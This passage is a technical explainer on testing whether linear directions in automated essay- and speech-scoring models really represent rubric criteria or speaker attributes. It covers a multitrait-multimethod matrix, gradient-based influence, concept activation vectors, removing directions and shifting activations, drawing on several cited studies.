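The partial correlation may slightly understate the direction's relationship to organization, because organization scores contain rater error and word counts don't. If two raters' organization scores correlate at .60, correcting for this error raises the partial correlation to about .20. Length may also be part of the criterion, since an essay needs a certain number of paragraphs before there is much to organize. In that case, controlling for length removes some of the differences in organization. Comparing essays of equal length that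 differ in organization avoids this problem.

The developer should repeat the calculation, holding other trait scores constant instead of length. If a direction's correlation with the organization score disappears when the conventions score is held constant, the direction may represent general quality or a halo effect in the raters' scores.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with questionnaires and ratings. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and examining all the correlations together. Measures of the same trait should agree even if the methods differ, and they should agree more than measures of different traits that share a method.

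In this invented example, the traits are organization and conventions, and the methods are raters and directions:

| | Organization, raters | Conventions, raters | Organization, direction | Conventions, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization, raters | (.82) | | | |
| Conventions, raters | .50 | (.84) | | |
| Organization, direction | .60 | .53 | (.92) | |
| Conventions, direction | .51 | .58 | .80 | (.93) |

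The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, which Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* describes as estimates such as internal consistency. For a direction, one can compute it twice from separate halves of the responses and correlate the two sets of projections. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) restates the criteria for reading the matrix, which can be applied here as follows:

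- The reliabilities should be the highest numbers. They are.
- Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially. The values are .60 and .58.
- These values should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, which are .53 and .51. They do, but not by much.
- They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The raters pass with .50, but the two directions fail with .80.

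The two directions therefore have much more in common with each other than with the raters' scores for the criteria they are named after. They might both reflect length or general quality. If the developer had looked only at the .60 and .58, both directions would have seemed acceptable.

*Framing, Judging, Steering* (2026) reports a much clearer pattern in language models' grades for three skills in using generative AI. Different graders' scores for the same skill correlated .49 on average. Scores for different skills correlated .08 within one grader and .06 across graders. However, two of the three graders were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and models from one company may make similar mistakes, which would raise the .49. Directions have a related problem because developers usually compute them from raters' scores. The scores in the matrix should come from different raters, or the raters' personal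 habits will count as agreement.

Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison with the directions themselves, using short answers, emails and essays from an English test. They measured how similar a criterion's direction was to the same criterion's directions in other tasks, then subtracted its average similarity to the directions of other criteria in the same task. The difference was 0.37 for emails and 0.61 for essays, but −0.22 for short answers. Grammar and vocabulary therefore had recognizable directions of their own in the two longer tasks, while the directions for short answers depended more on the task than on the criterion.

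### New prompts

A "relevance" direction that actually tracks words about sleep could work on the school-day question but would fail on a question about school uniforms, where hardly anyone would mention sleep.

To test this, a developer finds the direction using responses to some prompts and applies it to responses to another, as Chi and colleagues did with their probes. Their best results for Qwen3-8B on new prompts ranged from a QWK of .542 for conventions to .697 for narrativity. The developer can also check whether the direction ranks the new responses correctly, because a change of topic can move all the projections up or down together, which would lower QWK even if the ranking were correct.

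If a direction fails this test but works for one question, an agency can still use it to check scores on that question, as long as the agency doesn't describe it as a general measure of relevance.

### From prediction to influence

All the tests so far concern recoverability. The gradient of the score with respect to the activation can measure influence, since it points in the direction that raises the score fastest. If the activation goes straight into a regression head, the gradient is the head's weights $w$.

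Take an activation with two numbers and a gradient $g$ of (3, 0), so that only the first number affects the score. For the direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, the cosine with the gradient is

$$\frac{u \cdot g}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert g \rVert} = \frac{0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 0}{1 \times 3} = 0.6$$

If the second number matched the raters' organization scores exactly, a probe could use it to predict organization perfectly. Moving the activation along the direction (0, 1) would still leave the score unchanged.

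The cosine of 0.6 doesn't show that organization influences the score, either. Moving along (0.6, 0.8) changes the score only because the first number increases, and that number might represent length. So a direction needs to pass the separation test before its influence can support a claim about a criterion. The cosine also ignores the size of the gradient. If $g$ were (0.03, 0), the cosine would still be 0.6, but the same step would change the score by a hundredth as much.

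### Two models that score spoken English

In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) measured recoverability and influence separately in two models that score spoken English, to find out whether the scores depended on attributes such as gender and first language. They tested these attributes and proficiency levels as concepts. They did not test rubric criteria, so using the method for organization or relevance extends their work.

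The main data came from BULATS, a business English test. Examiners had scored 1,657 training speakers from 0 to 6 on short answers about themselves and their work. One model used BERT to score automatic transcripts, while the other, built on the speech model Whisper, also received the audio. The models' scores correlated with the examiners' at .76 and .79, respectively, on speakers outside the training set.

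For each concept, the researchers computed a concept activation vector. They measured recoverability by the balanced accuracy of the underlying classifier, which averages its accuracies for speakers who fit the concept and speakers who don't, and is 50 percent by chance. Their measure of influence is one minus the cosine, averaged over $N$ speakers:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{u \cdot g_i}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert g_i \rVert}\right)$$

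A $B$ of 1 means no influence. A value below 1 means that moving along the direction raises the score, and a value above 1 means that it lowers it. In the two-dimensional example, (0.6, 0.8) has a $B$ of 0.4 and (0, 1) has a $B$ of 1. Because $B$ is an average, it could also be 1 if a concept raised half the speakers' scores and lowered the other half's.

The table shows some of the results. The score gap is the average examiner score of speakers who fit the concept minus the average score of those who don't. The last column uses directions from a sparse autoencoder.

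| Concept | Score gap | Layer | Recoverability (%) | Influence | Influence, sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level A2 or above | 2.51 | BERT 1 | 88.1 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| | | BERT 2 | 87.4 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Female | 0.00 | BERT 2 | 51.8 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| | | Whisper, head input | 85.0 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| First language Dutch | 0.82 | BERT 1 | 66.2 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| | | BERT 2 | 65.6 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
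| | | Whisper, head input | 88.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| First language Gujarati | −0.45 | BERT 2 | 66.4 | 1.10 | 1.15 |

Gender in the Whisper model is the clearest case of an attribute that can be recovered but has little influence. The classifier identified gender with 85.0 percent accuracy, which is plausible because the model receives audio and pitch differs between men and women. However, gender's influence was 1.02, which is close to none. Labroo and colleagues conclude that the fact that a model encodes an attribute is not in itself evidence of bias.

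The 85.0 percent is probably too high, because the researchers measured recoverability on the same speakers they had used to train the classifier. This layer has 2,048 dimensions, and only 1,256 of the training speakers had a recorded gender. With more dimensions than speakers, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups perfectly, even random ones. A penalty on large weights limited this, and the classifier reached only 64.9 percent for Italian speakers at the same layer. The researchers attribute the better recoverability at this layer to what it represents, but its size could explain part of the difference. BERT's second layer has only 20 dimensions, which gives a classifier much less room to memorize speakers. Testing on new speakers, or retraining with shuffled gender labels, would show how much of the 85.0 percent comes from memorization.

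The result for Dutch speakers looks more like bias, since the value fell from 0.91 to 0.52 between BERT's two layers. But the examiners did score Dutch speakers 0.82 points higher, and Labroo and colleagues warn that any measured influence has to be interpreted with such gaps in mind. The "Dutch" direction may mostly reflect proficiency, much as the "organization" direction above mostly reflected length.

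A rough calculation supports this. The reported errors and correlations imply that examiner scores have a standard deviation of about 1.25. If the scores of Dutch and other speakers are normally distributed with that spread, a cutoff halfway between their averages would classify about 63 percent of each group correctly. A direction that represents only proficiency could therefore come close to the classifier's 65.6 percent accuracy. Comparing Dutch speakers with others who had the same examiner score would be a better test of bias.

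The fall from 0.91 to 0.52 may also be partly due to layer size, since the first layer has 600 dimensions and the second has 20. Cosines for random directions are typically about 0.04 in the first layer and 0.22 in the second, so both values differ from 1 by roughly twice the typical cosine for their layer. The value of 1.11 for female speakers differs from 1 by only half the typical cosine for the 20-dimensional layer. Labroo and colleagues do not report values for random directions, which would have made the layers easier to compare.

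The paper describes the Whisper model's values as close to 1 for all speaker attributes. But at the model's last layer before the output, Dutch had a value of 0.89, and the three proficiency levels had 0.88 or 0.89. The measure therefore didn't distinguish Dutch, which shouldn't affect the score, from proficiency, which the test is meant to measure.

On a second collection of recordings, *Speak & Improve*, BERT's value for level B1 or above fell from 0.77 to 0.23 between its layers. The collection didn't include gender, so the researchers inferred it with another program. Gender was clearly recoverable only at the input to Whisper's head, again with an influence of 1.02.

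### Why the sparse autoencoder didn't help

Labroo and colleagues hoped that a sparse autoencoder would separate concepts that overlap in the activations. They trained the classifiers on the autoencoder's features and converted the directions back to the original activation space. This raised recoverability, and every concept became at least weakly usable. But most of the influence values moved toward 1. For Dutch speakers at BERT's second layer, the value rose from 0.52 to 0.92.

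They attribute this to the autoencoder's training, which teaches it to reconstruct the activation as a whole without giving extra weight to the parts that affect the score. They suggest also training the autoencoder to reproduce the scoring model's output, or penalizing errors more when they affect the score.

The value for Dutch may also have risen because the new direction is purer. If the autoencoder separated Dutch from proficiency, the value should move toward 1. But the value for level A2 at the same layer also rose, from 0.46 to 0.67, which is evidence against this explanation because proficiency should influence the score. The value for level B2 fell from 0.76 to 0.68, however, so the autoencoder didn't weaken every direction. The value for Dutch changed by far the most, and part of that change may be an improvement.

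### Edits of one criterion

Controlled edits, such as those that turned Response A into C and D, can test the direction as well as the score. Suppose a developer is testing a proposed direction for reasoning. Response A projects to 2.0. Response D, which has a different but equally relevant fact, projects to 1.9, and so does a copy of A with three misspellings. Response C, whose conclusion doesn't follow from its fact, projects to 0.8. This is the right pattern for a reasoning direction, because only the edit that damaged the reasoning changed the projection much.

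If C had stayed near 2.0, the direction would not follow reasoning, even if it predicted the raters' reasoning scores well. If the misspellings had lowered the projection to 1.0, the direction would mix reasoning with conventions. The developer can also compare the projection with the score. If the projection falls for C but the score doesn't, the model encodes the flawed reasoning but doesn't use it in scoring.

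The edits should be new, since a direction computed from a set of edited essays is almost certain to respond to those edits. Accidental changes are a risk here too. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the version with damaged spelling and punctuation also lost the capital letters at the start of its sentences, and a direction for grammar might respond to the missing capitals.

### Removing a direction

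The gradient describes very small changes. To see the effect of larger ones, a developer can alter the activation while the model is running and let the later layers finish. Removing a direction $u$ of length 1 subtracts the activation's projection onto it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

An essay at (2, 1) projects to 2.0 on the direction (0.6, 0.8), so removing that direction leaves (0.8, −0.6). *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that the information may still be there after removal, so neither a large change in score nor an unchanged score shows whether the model needed it.

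Jiang's example is an activation that stores the same fact twice, as $(y, y)$. If the probe found the first copy, removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the fact from the second copy without loss. Although the activation still contains the fact, the score collapses if the model uses the first copy and stays the same if it uses the second.

Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After he removed the probe's direction, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 networks. He therefore recommends training a new probe after every removal. If a new probe can still detect organization after the removal, an unchanged essay score doesn't show that the model ignores organization.

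A stronger test is to remove directions one at a time until no linear probe does better than chance, then compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. On two of Jiang's tasks, removing a single direction had reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9 percent of its original value. Removing the whole set eliminated 78 to 98 percent of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random sets eliminated less than 4 percent.

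The random comparison was essential on the bracket task, where the procedure removed 100 of 128 dimensions without bringing the probes down to chance, and removing 100 random directions was also very damaging. Jiang notes that information may survive in a form no linear probe can read. In a scoring model, removing everything that predicts organization will probably also remove information about length. A developer could remove only the directions that predict length and see whether this changes the score as much as removing the organization directions does.

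### Shifting activations along a direction

Shifting adds a multiple of the direction instead of subtracting it, $h' = h + \alpha u$. Huang and colleagues did this while their models scored essays damaged on one criterion. They expected that, if a model controlled the criteria separately, adding the grammar direction would help an essay with damaged grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction.

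Adding the matching direction raised scores by 0.17 to 0.36 points for five of the six criteria. But across all comparisons, it raised them by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched direction did, or 1.74 percent of the effect. The advantage was about as small in the seven models that agreed best with raters. Random directions lowered scores by about 0.10 points, so random disturbance doesn't explain the increase.

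The researchers also checked whether overlap between the directions hid a difference in their effects. For each pair of criteria, they removed from each direction the part it shared with the other. Compared with random directions, the remaining parts still raised scores by 0.194 points for the matching direction and 0.181 for the mismatched one, a difference that could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues conclude that the criteria share one dominant control.

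That conclusion may go too far, because the models gave a holistic score. If a model scored grammar and vocabulary separately and added the points, shifting its activations toward better vocabulary would raise the total by the same amount whether the essay's grammar or its vocabulary was damaged. The matching direction would then have no advantage, even though the model scored the criteria independently. A model with a separate output for each trait would allow a better test, since shifting along the organization direction should raise the organization score without changing the conventions score.

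The direction for argument relevance was among the most distinct from the others, but adding it had no detectable effect on the score (−0.08 points, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.02). Spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect. These models were not fine-tuned for scoring, and the median correlation between their scores and the raters' was only .41, so a model trained for scoring might behave differently.

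### Asking raters to name the direction

A developer who already calls a direction "organization" will tend to see organization in the essays at its high end. To check the label, trained raters who don't know it can compare pairs of essays, one with a high projection on the direction and one with a low projection, and choose the criterion on which the two differ most. The essays in each pair should match in length and total score, because otherwise the raters could choose whichever criterion they associate with longer or better essays.

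Raters who guessed among four criteria would choose the intended one for about 5 of 20 pairs. If the raters choose "organization" for 14, they are very unlikely to be guessing. If they mostly choose "vocabulary", the label is wrong. If they disagree with each other, the direction may mix several qualities or follow a property that the rubric doesn't mention. The list should therefore include "none of these", with space for raters to describe what they noticed.

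In Huang and colleagues' study, two graders did a similar but easier task. For each of 104 edited essays, they compared the original with the damaged version, knowing that the damage affected one criterion, and they identified that criterion every time. Their answers validate the edits, but not the directions computed from them. To test a direction, the developer would need to give raters essays selected by their projections onto it, preferably unedited essays by students who had no part in the earlier steps.
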